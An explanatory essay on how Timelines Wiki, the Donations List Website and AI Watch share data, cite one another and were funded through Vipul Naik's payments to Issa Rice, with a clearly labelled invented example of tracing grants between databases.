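# How Timelines Wiki, the Donations List Website and AI Watch fit together

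## The three projects, their makers and their funding

Timelines Wiki, the Donations List Website (DLW) and AI Watch are public reference sites that cover the overlapping fields of AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm), effective altruism (a movement concerned with doing the most good with a given amount of money or time) and philanthropy more broadly. Timelines Wiki holds chronologies of organizations, fields and ideas. DLW is a database of donations. AI Watch is a database of people, organizations and products in AI safety, and a sister site, Org Watch, extends it to other fields. Issa Rice and Vipul Naik did most of the work on these sites, and Naik paid for much of it. How far the sites work as a single body of records depends on what data they share, how they cite each other and who has used them together.

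Naik runs several public data projects under his own name. Besides the donations site, he lists a tool for looking up Wikipedia page views, a public record of the contract work he has paid for, and a low-priority database of ridership on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. Rice is a programmer and writer who began doing occasional paid work for Naik in 2015 and regular work in early 2016. According to Contract work, the portal where Naik publishes these payments, Rice has written Wikipedia articles, blog posts and a good deal of code, and has recruited and helped manage other workers.

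### What each site holds

DLW records donations that are public or that someone has explicitly shared. According to Rice's *Donations List Website*, a tutorial for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the donors are individuals (mostly from effective altruism and the neighboring rationality community), private foundations and other bodies. The data are stored in a MySQL database and shown mostly as tables. By default the main page shows the top 30 donors, donees (recipients of donations) and cause areas (labels for a donation's purpose). Each donor and each donee has a page, as does each pair of the two. For example, the page for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, lists all the recorded grants from the first to the second, along with documents that mention both. An organization that both gives and receives has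 two separate pages.

"Influencer" pages track money that a person or organization directed but did not give. The page for GiveWell, which evaluates charities, compares the money GiveWell claims to have moved with the money that donors or recipients have reported. Most pages also accept a cause area filter, set in the page address, which hides donations whose cause area does not match a given text. With the filter set to "AI safety", Open Philanthropy's page shows only its AI safety grants.

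Timelines Wiki looks different because its pages are wiki articles that people write by hand. A typical one is the *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, about an organization that studies how to prevent suffering in the far future. Its main table has columns for the year, the month and date, the event type and the details, and its 19 rows run from June 2006 to February 2018. Four rows record web domain registrations. Others cover papers, talks and blog posts, and one covers a round of AI safety grants in July 2015 in which a researcher at the institute received funding. The page has 25 numbered references, but it is unfinished. Only six of the 19 rows have an event type, a table meant for the "big picture" has headings but no entries, and the section on feedback contains only the word "FIXME". A "meta information" block near the bottom has headings for how the timeline came about,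 what it still lacks and how to update it, but the last two are empty.

AI Watch is also a database, with a PHP interface on top of MySQL. Its *About* page, which Rice wrote, lists three tables: people, organizations and positions. A position links a person to an organization and can have start and end dates, though Rice had left out many of these dates because they are hard to find. The site tracks products too, such as websites and software tools.

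Rice says he has no firm rules for inclusion. For people, he generally looks for public work on AI safety that is new or that summarizes the subject in an original way, and a couple of blog posts can be enough. He also adds office managers at AI safety organizations, though he doubts this is ideal. For companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, he adds only the safety staff if he can identify them, and otherwise adds everyone. He leaves out funders, hoping that DLW will cover them. Org Watch's *About* page calls its criteria "completely arbitrary".

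### The order of events

All of these sites were started within a period of about 18 months. Rice says active development of the Donations List Website began in January 2017, which is consistent with the payment record showing that he earned $155 for data entry that month. At the time of his tutorial, the site was still in pre-release, with a launch planned for the end of 2019.

The best evidence for when Timelines Wiki began is also a payment. The earliest one for the wiki on Rice's page of the portal is $200 in March 2017, for "content migration". Work on the wiki had therefore begun by then, but the payment doesn't show when it went online. The word "migration" suggests that some of the material was older than the wiki, and Rice had earned $420 in April 2016 for work in timeline format on Wikipedia.

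AI Watch dates from October 23, 2017. Rice began to add positions outside AI safety on June 17, 2018, and Org Watch got its own subdomain four days later. Rice earned the most through the portal in 2017 and 2018, about $55,000 of the roughly $80,000 it shows for him between 2015 and June 2025.

### Who wrote what

DLW is Naik's site. Rice writes that Naik created and maintains it, with contributions from Rice, while Naik says in *Donation history* that it was "created by Issa Rice and me". Rice's description is probably closer to how they ran it, since Naik lists the site among his own projects and the code is in his GitHub account. Rice's contributions were still substantial. In July 2017, for instance, he spent about five and a half working days merging duplicate donees, adding a measure of how similar donors are and expanding the notes column.

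Rice wrote all of the website code for AI Watch, modeling the design on Naik's sites. He credits Sebastian Sanchez, Amana Rice and Naik as the other contributors to the data. Org Watch has the same credits because it runs on the same code.

Authorship on Timelines Wiki varies by page. Rice wrote the initial versions of many timelines, such as the timeline of the Foundational Research Institute. Naik later expanded some of them, including the timeline of AI safety.

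### How the money worked

Naik paid Rice mainly through a payment for each finished task and a stipend on top. The contract work portal publishes both but breaks down only the task payments by project.

Naik set up the portal to help outsiders, the workers and himself understand the work and its impact. Each row in its task lists covers one job and gives the worker, the "venue" (the site the work was for), the type of task, the completion date, the payer, the amount and often a note. For example, the Contract work row for the July 2017 work on DLW shows $300 from Naik and links to the relevant code changes. That is about $55 a day. Later rows give hourly rates of $7.50 for some research that Rice did mostly in 2018 and $12 for data processing in 2025. These rates are low for programming, and they make more sense alongside a stipend.

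Rice's page on the portal gives a total for each venue. The table below sets these next to the starting dates.

| Project | Work under way | Rice's first task payment | Rice's task payments to June 2025 | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLW | January 2017 | January 2017: $155, data entry | $4,332.75 | 2018: $2,007.28 |
| Timelines Wiki | By March 2017 | March 2017: $200, content migration | $5,848.75 | 2017: $1,895.00 |
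| AI Watch | October 23, 2017 | November 2017: $150, data entry | $500.45 | 2017: $150.00 |
| Org Watch | June 17, 2018 | June 2018: $396, data entry | $1,795.04 | 2018: $497.98 |

Together the four come to about $12,500, or 38% of the $32,939 that Rice earned from all tasks. Much of the rest was for work on Wikipedia articles and on other wikis and data projects. On Timelines Wiki, Rice earned $2,598 for creating timeline pages, nearly all of it in 2017 and 2018, and slightly more, about $2,700, for coding, including a payment of between $275 and $420 every December from 2020 to 2024.

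These figures cover only Rice, so they leave out part of each project's full cost, including anything Naik paid to other workers and the value of Naik's own time. Not all of the money came from Naik. The portal lists $645 from Peter Hurford in 2017, and one commenter on Rice's tutorial says they funded exactly $645 of work on DLW, passed through Naik to Rice. These are very likely the same money. If so, it covered about two fifths of the $1,645 Rice earned from DLW tasks that year.

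The biggest omission is the stipend, which no page divides among the projects. Naik's stipends to Rice add up to about $45,800, well above the total for tasks. The stipend was $1,500 in every month but one from March 2017 to April 2018. It fell to $540 in May 2018, and has been below $100 in all but one month since the start of 2021.

This matters most for AI Watch, whose $500 in task payments would be a remarkably small sum for a working database. AI Watch's own page explains the gap: the published figures cover only task payments, while Rice also developed the site during working time that the stipend paid for. The monthly figures on the portal bear him out. Rice received task payments for AI Watch in four months up to the end of 2019, and in each of them the amount equals his total for data entry that month. So all $360.33 of it seems to have been for filling the database, and none for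 building it. The first AI Watch payment that matches a coding task is $5.41, in April 2020, two and a half years after he started. (He did earn about $148 for coding on Org Watch in the spring of 2019, which will have benefited AI Watch as well.)

It is hard to say how much of the stipend belongs to AI Watch. Rice writes that this could be calculated from the share of his time he spent on the site, and that he would add the calculation at some point, but the page has no such figure. He mentions a limit of one day per week on the AI Watch work he did on Naik's time. For a five-day week, one day's share of a $1,500 stipend would be $300 a month, twice what the portal shows for AI Watch in November 2017. This is only a rough guide, since the limit was temporary and Rice may not have used all of it, but it suggests that a few months of stipend could exceed his total task payments for the site.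 The same problem affects the figures for DLW and Timelines Wiki if Rice worked on them during stipend time, though their task payments at least include a good deal of coding.

By January 2018, Naik had spent around $75,000 on contract work across all workers and projects. He notes that some people would call this a donation, but he does not, because he was paying for work he directly controlled. When he entered Hurford's donations in DLW, he likewise left out the contract work Hurford had sponsored. DLW is therefore unlikely to list the money that funded these sites.

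Under the heading on how the timeline was built, the Timelines Wiki page on the Foundational Research Institute has the sentence "Funding information for this timeline is available," but it gives no amount or payer. The place to look is the portal, which has a field for the particular piece of work that a payment was for, so it can record the cost of a single timeline. The monthly totals give some idea of the scale. In February 2018, when Rice was collecting most of the references for this timeline, he earned $50 for creating timeline pages and $25 for updating them. As with AI Watch, those sums leave out the stipend, which was $1,500 that month.

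## What the code and documentation show about shared data

Rice meant AI Watch to leave funders to DLW, but he writes on the AI Watch About page that he hopes DLW's coverage of them will be "eventually integrated with AI Watch somehow". The remark comes in his notes on which people to include, so he was probably thinking of individual donors. AI Watch's database does list some people who work at grantmakers, including three fund advisors and a grant evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

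There is no evidence that the integration happened. The script that rebuilds the AI Watch database loads tables for people, positions, organizations, products, documents and research agendas, but none for donations or grants. The setup instructions don't involve DLW either. The documentation does include one command for copying organization data from DLW, but that command doesn't copy donations.

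### Where each site keeps its records

DLW and AI Watch both run on MySQL and PHP but use separate databases, named `donations` and `aiwatch` in Rice's commands. Each site has a public GitHub repository with its code and data, so anyone can rebuild either site on their own computer.

AI Watch keeps the master copy of its data in text files. To add a job at 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, a contributor opens the file for that organization, types a row with the person, title, dates and sources, and runs a script that reloads the database. The script first deletes the existing tables, which would erase anything entered directly into the database. To keep DLW's data in AI Watch permanently, Rice would therefore have to add it to the text files or write code that queried DLW whenever a page needed it.

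AI Watch and Org Watch are much more closely connected. According to the AI Watch README, the file of instructions that comes with the code, they share both code and a database. Correcting a job title that appears on both sites therefore takes only one edit. The code uses the first part of the web address to tell which site a visitor wants.

Timelines Wiki has no comparable tables. It runs on wiki software, which stores each article, including any timeline rows, as a block of text. A reader can search for an organization's name, but the wiki has no column of organizations for another database to match against.

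### The export command

At the end of the AI Watch README, under the heading "Notes to self", Rice keeps a command for exporting organization data from DLW. It selects 18 columns from the table of donees in the `donations` database, keeping only the rows whose cause area contains "ai risk" (MySQL normally ignores capitals in such a search). It writes the result to `temp.tsv`, a tab-separated text file.

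The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a useful example for this command because all three projects cover it. The README includes the command but not its output, so the last column below shows the expected contents of MIRI's row, based on other pages.

| Columns | What they appear to record | Expected for MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| `donee` | The name DLW uses | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
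| `former_name` | An earlier name | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence |
| `website`, `contact_email`, `country` | Contact details and location | United States, for the country |
| `key_people` | Founders or leading staff | Probably Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others |
| `launch_date`, `launch_date_precision`, `launch_date_url` | The starting date, how exact it is and a page that supports it | July 27, 2000, exact to the day |
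| `facebook_username`, `instagram_username`, `medium_username`, `pinterest_username`, `tumblr_subdomain`, `twitter_username`, `youtube_username` | Account names on seven social media and blogging sites | MIRI's account names, where it has them |
| `timelines_wiki_page` | The organization's article on Timelines Wiki | Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| `wikipedia_page` | Its Wikipedia article | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |

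Contributors to AI Watch have to enter a year, month and day for every date, because MySQL rejects anything less. A separate column records the precision, so June 1, 2023 with the precision "month" means June 2023. AI Watch uses this method for the dates of people's jobs, and the names of DLW's three launch date columns suggest that DLW uses it for launch dates.

For MIRI, the date and the former name come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It records that Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the organization on July 27, 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It also covers earlier events, such as the release ten weeks earlier of a version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", which was "rushed out" in time for a gathering. DLW's launch date columns can't hold this kind of background, so the `timelines_wiki_page` column is useful.

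This one record can connect all three projects. The name in `donee` leads to MIRI's donations in DLW, and `timelines_wiki_page` leads to its history on the wiki. None of the 18 columns links to AI Watch, so the name has to be used instead. AI Watch spells it the same way. Its table of documents about organizations includes a 2019 blog post by Jeff Kaufman on hiring in effective altruism, with "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" listed as one of the organizations concerned.

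But the command doesn't make these connections by itself. It copies no donors, amounts or donation dates, and it selects rows by cause area without including the cause area in the file. The README has no command to load `temp.tsv` into AI Watch. Since Rice put the command in AI Watch's documentation and limited it to AI risk, he probably wanted it for filling in AI Watch's entries on organizations, but he doesn't explain what he did with the file.

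Some organizations would be missing from the file because DLW records donations separately from its descriptions of the donees. For example, DLW's page for Ark, an education organization, lists a $350,000 grant from the Gates Foundation in 2017, but according to a note on the page, the system has no donee information for Ark. An AI safety group in the same position would be missing from Rice's export even though DLW had a record of its funding.

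### Using donation data to find people

Rice writes in his tutorial that DLW's data helped him find the names of people involved in various cause areas, which made data collection for AI Watch and Org Watch faster. He does not say how many people he found this way or how much time it saved.

A list that Rice saved on GitHub in March 2019 (riceissa, 2019) gives some idea of how this could work. The list is the output of a query on DLW's table of donors. It has 56 entries, all individuals or couples, with their websites and any notes on them. Some notes mention jobs. For example, the note for Edwin Evans describes him as chairman of MIRI's board, the kind of position AI Watch tracks.

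At least five of the people on this list also appear, with the same spelling, in the shared database of AI Watch and Org Watch: Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson, Brian Tomasik, Pablo Stafforini and Josh Rosenberg. Rice may have found them through DLW, but their entries cite archived pages from the organizations' own websites, and the README recommends team pages, LinkedIn, blog posts and Facebook as sources, without mentioning DLW. Most likely, DLW gave Rice names to look up, and he then found the evidence for their jobs elsewhere.

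### What happens when a record changes

Rice's list of donors is a one-time copy, so it doesn't reflect any changes Naik has made to DLW since March 2019. For example, the note on Peter Hurford gives January 21, 2019 as the date his totals were last checked, and would still give that date if Naik had checked them again the next month. The `temp.tsv` file has the same limitation. Running the command again would update the file, but someone has to remember to do it, and none of the 18 columns shows when DLW last updated a row.

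A live link, by contrast, fetches the current record each time. The `timelines_wiki_page` column is between the two. Its text is a copy and can go out of date, but as long as it leads to the right article, the reader gets the latest version.

Name changes are probably the biggest problem, because names connect records in DLW to those in AI Watch. Hurford now goes by Peter Wildeford. Rice's 2019 list has his old name, while an AI Watch entry that a contributor reviewed in April 2024 has the new one, following the README's rule to use a person's newest name. A program that matched the two by name would treat him as two people. The README includes a check for people entered twice, but it would miss this case because it looks for matching surnames within a single organization in AI Watch. Couples are also a problem, since DLW's list has "Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise" as one donor, while AI Watch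 has a separate entry for each of them.

Organizations also change their names. AI Watch's row for Kaufman's blog post has "Open Philanthropy" in the organizations column and the older "Open Philanthropy Project" in the notes, probably because someone updated one and not the other. The same mismatch can easily occur between two databases. If DLW's `former_name` column were filled in, a program could try the old name when a search for the new one finds nothing.

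Mismatched cause labels are harder to notice. The export command searches for "ai risk", but the examples in Rice's tutorial use "AI safety", as do many AI Watch entries. The tutorial's examples filter donations, whereas the command checks the donee's label, so they could both be right. But if Naik changed the donees' label to "AI safety", the command would miss those organizations and produce a shorter or empty file without an error message. Rice acknowledges in the tutorial that DLW sometimes words the same cause area differently. He could avoid the problem by searching for `ai risk|ai safety`, which matches either phrase.

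Renamed pages are a smaller problem, because wiki software normally leaves a redirect at the old title, so an outdated entry in `timelines_wiki_page` would usually still work. But someone has to fill in that column, and starting a new timeline on the wiki doesn't add it to DLW.

Deletions are harder to apply across the sites. AI Watch has a loose policy of removing personal information on request if there is a good reason and the information isn't easy to find elsewhere. Removing someone from AI Watch would not remove them from DLW's `key_people` column, a timeline or a copy someone had already made. Each would need a separate edit, and it might not be possible to edit a private copy.

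### What others may do with the data

Rice has released all of AI Watch's code and data under CC0, a legal tool for putting work in the public domain. This covers Org Watch too, since the two share a repository. Anyone may copy, change or republish the material, even commercially, without asking permission or giving credit.

The licensing of DLW is less clear. Its code and data are also public, but the header on its pages contains no licence. Naik instead asks people who share a page to mention that the data are preliminary, or to check with him before leaving that out. Public access doesn't by itself give permission to republish the data, so anyone planning to release a modified version of DLW should look for a licence in the repository or ask Naik first.

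At least one outside project, GiveWiki, has used this open data. GiveWiki ranks charitable projects by which ones experienced donors support, and it describes Naik's repository as one of its big sources of donation data. It combined this data with public grant data from Open Philanthropy and other funders to choose its top projects in AI safety.

Someone could also do much of what Rice hoped for without help from him or Naik. If they loaded both databases onto one MySQL server, a single query could match the `donee` column in DLW with the `organization` column in AI Watch and show an organization's staff alongside its donors. The results would omit organizations whose names differ between the databases until someone reconciled the names. The query could include the timelines only as links, through `timelines_wiki_page`, because the wiki has no table of organizations to match.

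## How the timelines cite the donations database and AI Watch

The `timelines_wiki_page` column links from DLW to the wiki. Most links in the other direction are footnotes, which editors add by hand when they use DLW as the source for a grant. The wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* is the best place to look for them. It runs from a 17th-century golem story to May 2025, and it had 444 references in May 2026.

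### Counting the citations

Three of the 444 references appear to be DLW donor pages. Number 90, "Open Philanthropy donations made (filtered to cause areas matching safety)", is used 29 times. Number 175, used three times, is the equivalent page for Effective Altruism Funds, which includes a fund for the long-term future. Number 177, used twice, is the page for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which assists researchers working on threats to humanity's survival. These 34 uses are in 33 rows because one row for February 2019 cites both Open Philanthropy's page and BERI's.

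None of these titles names DLW, so they have to be identified by their wording. Rice's tutorial uses the same phrase, "donations made", for the DLW page on Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, and the words in parentheses match DLW's cause area filter. The timeline also links to "Vipul Naik's donations portal" under "External links". All three references therefore very likely lead to DLW.

All 33 rows have the event type "Funding". The timeline has 60 rows of that type, so just over half of them cite DLW. For 27 rows it is the only source. Nearly all of these citations are for Open Philanthropy's grants:

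| Grantmaker | Rows on its grants | Rows citing DLW | Last row citing DLW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 30 | 29 | March 2022 |
| Long-Term Future Fund (part of Effective Altruism Funds) | 10 | 3 | April 2019 |
| BERI | 3 | 2 | February 2019 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 5 | 0 | None |

(The row for February 2019 counts under both Open Philanthropy and BERI.)

### One page for many grants

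Open Philanthropy publishes a separate page for each grant, so citing those pages would require a new reference for almost every row. An editor can instead cite Open Philanthropy's donor page on DLW with `cause_area_filter=safety` added to the address, which limits the page to the relevant grants. The filter matches text, so "safety" finds "AI safety" and any longer label that contains it, but it would also find a grant for food safety.

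The wiki software lets an editor write the footnote once and repeat it by name. The rows on a $264,525 grant to George Mason University in June 2016 and $30 million to OpenAI in March 2017 therefore link to the same page. Some rows use the footnote for several grants. The May 2018 row covers the first seven Open Philanthropy AI Fellows, $525,000 for the research organization Ought and $100,000 for AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop.

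Readers benefit mainly from seeing each grant next to others from the same funder. They can check whether the timeline has left any out, which is useful because its inclusion criteria cover only "most" of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. They can also check comparisons, such as the November 2019 row's description of a $1 million grant to Ought as double the previous $525,000, when it was about 1.9 times as large.

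The main thing the timelines leave out is the reasoning behind a grant. For August 2016, the AI safety timeline has one sentence on a $500,000 grant to MIRI, which gives only the amount. Open Philanthropy wrote about that grant at some length because it had found MIRI's work hard to assess, and it made the grant "despite our strong reservations" about MIRI's research.

The row on MIRI's next grant, $3.75 million in October 2017, is the only one of the 30 Open Philanthropy rows that doesn't cite DLW. It cites the funder's page and MIRI's blog instead, and gives two reasons for the grant. A machine learning researcher had written a "very positive review" of one of MIRI's papers, and Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in the field, so supporting MIRI looked less like an "outsized endorsement" of its approach. The page from Open Philanthropy (2017) also names the grant investigator,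 Nick Beckstead, and discloses that MIRI staff reviewed the text before publication.

DLW probably has some of this material too. The timeline's row for February 2019 quotes Open Philanthropy on the committee that had begun to set the size of some of its grants, but cites only DLW pages. The quotation most likely came from DLW's notes on the grant, though those notes include only what someone chose to copy.

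The filter can also exclude some of the grants that support a claim. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund announced 23 grants worth $923,150, with about half of the money going to AI safety. The timeline cites the Effective Altruism Funds page filtered to "AI safety", which should leave out the grants that make up the other half. A reader would have to remove the filter to check the total, unless a note on one of the remaining grants gives it.

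Amounts can change after an editor has copied them. The timeline gives $2,112,500 for Open Philanthropy's February 2019 grant to MIRI, while the funder's page on the grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), gives $2,652,500. The lower figure is probably not an error in DLW, because the MIRI timeline also gives it and cites Open Philanthropy's own page, which an editor retrieved in September 2019. Most likely, Open Philanthropy later raised the amount by $540,000 and updated its page. A reader following a direct link would see the new figure immediately, but a reader following a link to DLW would see it only if Naik or Rice had updated the record.

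Relying on one page for so many rows is a risk if DLW ever goes offline, but an editor could fix all 29 uses at once by adding an archived copy to reference 90.

### The February 2020 grant to MIRI

One row in the AI safety timeline combines DLW with another source. It covers the grants Open Philanthropy made in February 2020, $1.59 million to Ought and $7.7 million to MIRI. The row cites DLW for both amounts and for the fact that the Committee for Effective Altruism Support decided them. The same footnote supports a sentence saying that the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours also received money on the committee's advice.

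The rest of the row comes from a post that Rob Bensinger published on MIRI's blog on April 27, 2020. In it, MIRI called the two-year grant its largest to date and said that $1.46 million of it came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Delo's share is about 19% of the grant, so counting the full amount as Open Philanthropy's own giving would noticeably overstate that giving.

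The MIRI timeline gives the exact amount of the same grant, $7,703,750, and splits it into $6.24 million from Good Ventures, the usual source of Open Philanthropy's money, and $1.46 million from Delo. It cites a DLW page for these figures and MIRI's blog post only for the remark about the largest grant. If the editor put the DLW footnote in the right place, DLW also listed Delo's share, and the AI safety timeline could have cited DLW for the whole row.

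That footnote's retrieval date, which should be the day an editor consulted the source, is July 27, 2017, two and a half years before the grant. Many references in the AI safety timeline have the same date, so an editor most likely copied an old footnote and didn't change it. The filter in the title is also "AI risk" instead of "safety", so this link, like Rice's export command, would miss the MIRI grant if Naik had labeled the grant only "AI safety".

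### What changed after May 2020

Reference 90 in the AI safety timeline has a retrieval date of May 16, 2020, but editors kept using DLW after that. Seven of the reference's 29 uses are for later grants, from January 2021 to March 2022, including $11.4 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and $9.42 million for Redwood Research, which works on AI alignment. Someone must have added these rows after May 2020, but the date stayed the same because all 29 uses share one footnote. The date therefore doesn't show when an editor checked any particular grant.

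DLW's share of the citations fell after May 2020. Up to and including that month, 26 of the 37 funding rows cite it, compared with seven of the 23 later rows. The share fell mostly because the mix of funders changed. Every later row on an Open Philanthropy grant still cites DLW, but there are more rows on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and others, and on the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed with the cryptocurrency company FTX in November 2022. Those rows cite the funders' announcements or other public posts.

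For two funders, the citations switched from DLW to the funders' own material before May 2020. The first three rows on the Long-Term Future Fund cite DLW, while the seven from August 30, 2019 onward cite the fund's own reports or its managers' posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. The earlier BERI rows also cite DLW, but the row for its March 2020 grant to MIRI cites BERI's list of grants. The DLW footnotes for both funders date from August 18, 2019, so editors seem to have used DLW for the grants it covered by then and the funders' own material for later ones.

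The way funders publish their grants may explain why Open Philanthropy was different. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish one announcement per grant round, and the timeline usually gives each round one row, so citing the announcement is no more work than citing DLW. Open Philanthropy publishes a separate page for each grant, which makes DLW's single list more convenient to cite. This can't be the full explanation, since the first three Long-Term Future Fund rows cite DLW even though the fund announced those grants in rounds too.

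The timeline has no Open Philanthropy grants after March 2022 and no "Funding" rows after November 2022, although its other rows continue to May 2025. According to its inclusion criteria, recent grants may be missing. So the DLW citations end because editors stopped adding grants, and there is no sign that they switched to another source for Open Philanthropy.

### Other timelines use DLW less

The MIRI timeline has 21 rows with the event type "Financial". Only two cite DLW, and most of the others cite MIRI or the funder. One of the two is the row on the February 2020 grant. The other is on a fundraiser in the winter of 2005–2006, in which the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000. The row also lists Thiel, and later the Thiel Foundation, as important funders of MIRI until 2015, citing a page titled "Thiel Foundation donations made to Machine Intelligence Research Institute".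 Judging by its title, this is one of DLW's pages for a donor and donee pair.

This is probably the best use of DLW in any of these timelines. Donors announce grants but rarely announce that they have stopped giving, so the evidence for an end date has to be a list of donations over several years rather than a single grant page.

The *Timeline of the rationality community* on Timelines, which covers the people around the forum LessWrong and related blogs, doesn't cite DLW. It lists three Open Philanthropy grants from 2016 and cites the funder's page for each. Two of them, for $304,000 and $1,035,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and the third is the $500,000 grant to MIRI. Rice wrote the first version, and the last row is from October 2017.

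The $500,000 grant is in all three timelines. The MIRI and rationality timelines have the same text, with a quotation about Open Philanthropy's "strong reservations" and a link to the funder's page. Only the AI safety timeline cites DLW for the grant, and it leaves out the reservations. This may be partly because a major funder's opinion of MIRI's research is more important to a history of MIRI than to a history of the whole field, which has dozens of grants to cover.

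The wiki has no shared record of a grant that all three timelines could draw on, so editors copy rows from one page to another by hand. In *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Naik, who signs his reviews with his first name, asked in September 2024 for one such row to be copied to the MIRI timeline (Vipul, 2024). The row, from December 2022, is about MIRI's challenge to other AI organizations to publish their alignment plans. Naik also wants each row to be as self-contained as possible, which encourages editors to repeat details across pages. A correction to one copy then doesn't reach the others.

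### AI Watch as part of the history

The AI safety timeline covers AI Watch very differently from DLW. A row for October 2017, with the event type "Project", records AI Watch's first commit (saved change to the code) on October 23 and the start of work on the website the next day. Its two footnotes link to those commits. The timeline's summary of highlights for 2017 also lists AI Watch as an initiative that began toward the end of the year, alongside the AI Alignment Prize, a $5,000 prize for published research.

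No footnote in the timeline uses AI Watch as evidence about anyone else, even for the kind of fact AI Watch collects. The timeline cites a page on Open Philanthropy's website for Daniel Dewey's move there in 2015, and an archived copy of Redwood Research's site for the suggestion that two people started working there in 2019. The many rows on staff in the MIRI timeline also rely on other sources, such as MIRI's announcements and mailing list posts. An editor cited a personal communication from Amy Willey Labenz, a former employee, as a source on her career.

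This is not very surprising, because AI Watch lacks many start and end dates, which are what a timeline needs most. Its entries also cite the same kind of pages as the timelines do, so an editor who found a job there could follow the link and cite the original. If editors did this, AI Watch helped with the timelines without being cited in the footnotes.

Rice and Naik wrote this timeline, so its row on AI Watch records their own project as part of the history of AI safety. The facts in the row are well supported because the commits are public and dated. It is harder to judge whether AI Watch was important enough to include, since the inclusion criteria cover organizations, Open Philanthropy's grants, and fiction and commentary about AI, but not reference sites. Rows on two later websites, AI Safety Training in 2023 and AI Lab Watch in 2024 (which is unrelated to AI Watch), cite public announcements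 on LessWrong. Both footnotes for AI Watch lead to Rice's own work, which shows that he started the site but not that anyone else noticed it.

A row for AI Watch seems reasonable, since it is a public database devoted to the field. Its place among the highlights is more doubtful, because the same summary includes the $30 million grant to OpenAI and the conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, and contains no evidence that AI Watch had a comparable effect. The footnotes have retrieval dates from April 2020, so the editor who added them could have looked for signs of use over the previous two and a half years. Neither the row nor the summary mentions the connection, though readers can find it because Rice's name is in the footnotes and the section on how the timeline was built names both him and Naik. In the makers' favor, they didn't give DLW a row, although more than half of the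 funding rows depend on it.

A more awkward case is the MIRI timeline's row for July 14, 2017, which records the public circulation of the timeline itself under the event type "Outside review". Holden Karnofsky's 2012 post explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI has the same event type. The label is accurate in that Rice wrote the page from outside MIRI, but the row doesn't describe any effect on MIRI or any response from it. In September 2024 Vipul asked for explicit inclusion criteria for this timeline, like those of the AI safety timeline, and repeated the request in December. Criteria that covered the makers' own work would settle whether the row belongs there.

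## Who has used the records together, and how reliable they are

Rice himself is the clearest case of someone using the databases together. In the DLW tutorial, he describes becoming curious about money that went from Open Philanthropy to MIRI indirectly, through donors Open Philanthropy had funded. DLW records grants and donations but not who works where, so he also needed Org Watch.

### Tracing money through other organizations

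Rice looked for organizations that had received money from Open Philanthropy and donated to MIRI, which can be done with DLW alone. He also looked for people who worked at organizations Open Philanthropy had funded and had personally donated to MIRI, which requires both databases. He doesn't say what he found.

The following example is invented, including the two grantees (Alder Institute and Birch Lab) and the donor (Dana Reyes).

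| Database | Invented record |
|---|---|
| DLW | Open Philanthropy gives Alder Institute $400,000 in March 2018 |
| DLW | Open Philanthropy gives Birch Lab $200,000 in June 2018 |
| DLW | Alder Institute gives MIRI $10,000 in September 2018 |
| DLW | Dana Reyes gives MIRI $3,000 in December 2018 |
| Org Watch | Dana Reyes works at Birch Lab from 2015, with no end date |

To match organizations, Rice would compare Open Philanthropy's donees (Alder and Birch) with MIRI's donors (Alder and Reyes). Alder is on both lists. To match people, he would use Org Watch to list everyone with a position at Alder or Birch, then look for their names among MIRI's donors, where he would find Reyes.

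Neither match proves that Open Philanthropy's money reached MIRI. Alder may have other funders, and its grant may have been for a specific project. If Open Philanthropy provided 40% of Alder's income, it might be fair to trace $4,000 of the $10,000 back to Open Philanthropy, but neither database has the budgets needed for that calculation. Reyes may have given from savings. Org Watch is also missing many end dates, so Reyes may even have left Birch in 2016, two years before the grant.

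BERI is an example of a misleading match. Rice's tutorial mentions it as both a donor and a donee. According to Timelines, Open Philanthropy gave BERI about $400,000 in July 2017 and $250,000 in January 2019, and BERI gave MIRI $600,000 in February 2019. Rice's search would probably have found this match. But the money that went to MIRI was most likely Jaan Tallinn's. He funded BERI's grantmaking, including with a donation of about $5 million in December 2017, while Open Philanthropy's grants were for BERI's core functions and its work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

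Another problem with the search for people is that MIRI is itself an Open Philanthropy grantee, so any MIRI employee who donated to MIRI would match unless Rice excluded them. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a public list of those who have given $5,000 or more, shows $72,684 from Buck Shlegeris, and the AI safety timeline lists him at MIRI in June 2019. *Top Contributors* doesn't date his gifts, so he may have made them all before he worked there. It also includes a "Nathaniel Soares", who is very likely Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, so a search for exact names could miss him.

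Rice's method is therefore good for finding leads, but someone has to check the purpose and date of each grant before drawing conclusions about where the money came from.

Rice has also analyzed the donations data without Org Watch. *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data* (riceissa, July 2018) is a script that arranges the data in a grid, with a row for each donor, a column for each donee and cells showing how much each donor gave each donee in total. It loads tools for grouping similar rows and plotting them in three dimensions, so Rice was probably looking for donors who support the same recipients.

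### Use by other people

Outsiders have mostly used one project at a time, and they have reused DLW's data the most. Besides GiveWiki, the main example is OpenBook, a website for searching about 4,000 grants connected to effective altruism. Its maker found it hard to look things up on DLW's site, so he or she built a new interface, taking most of the data from DLW. The OpenBook team also removed some donations by the Gates Foundation and by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, because these dominated the data but had little to do with effective altruism.

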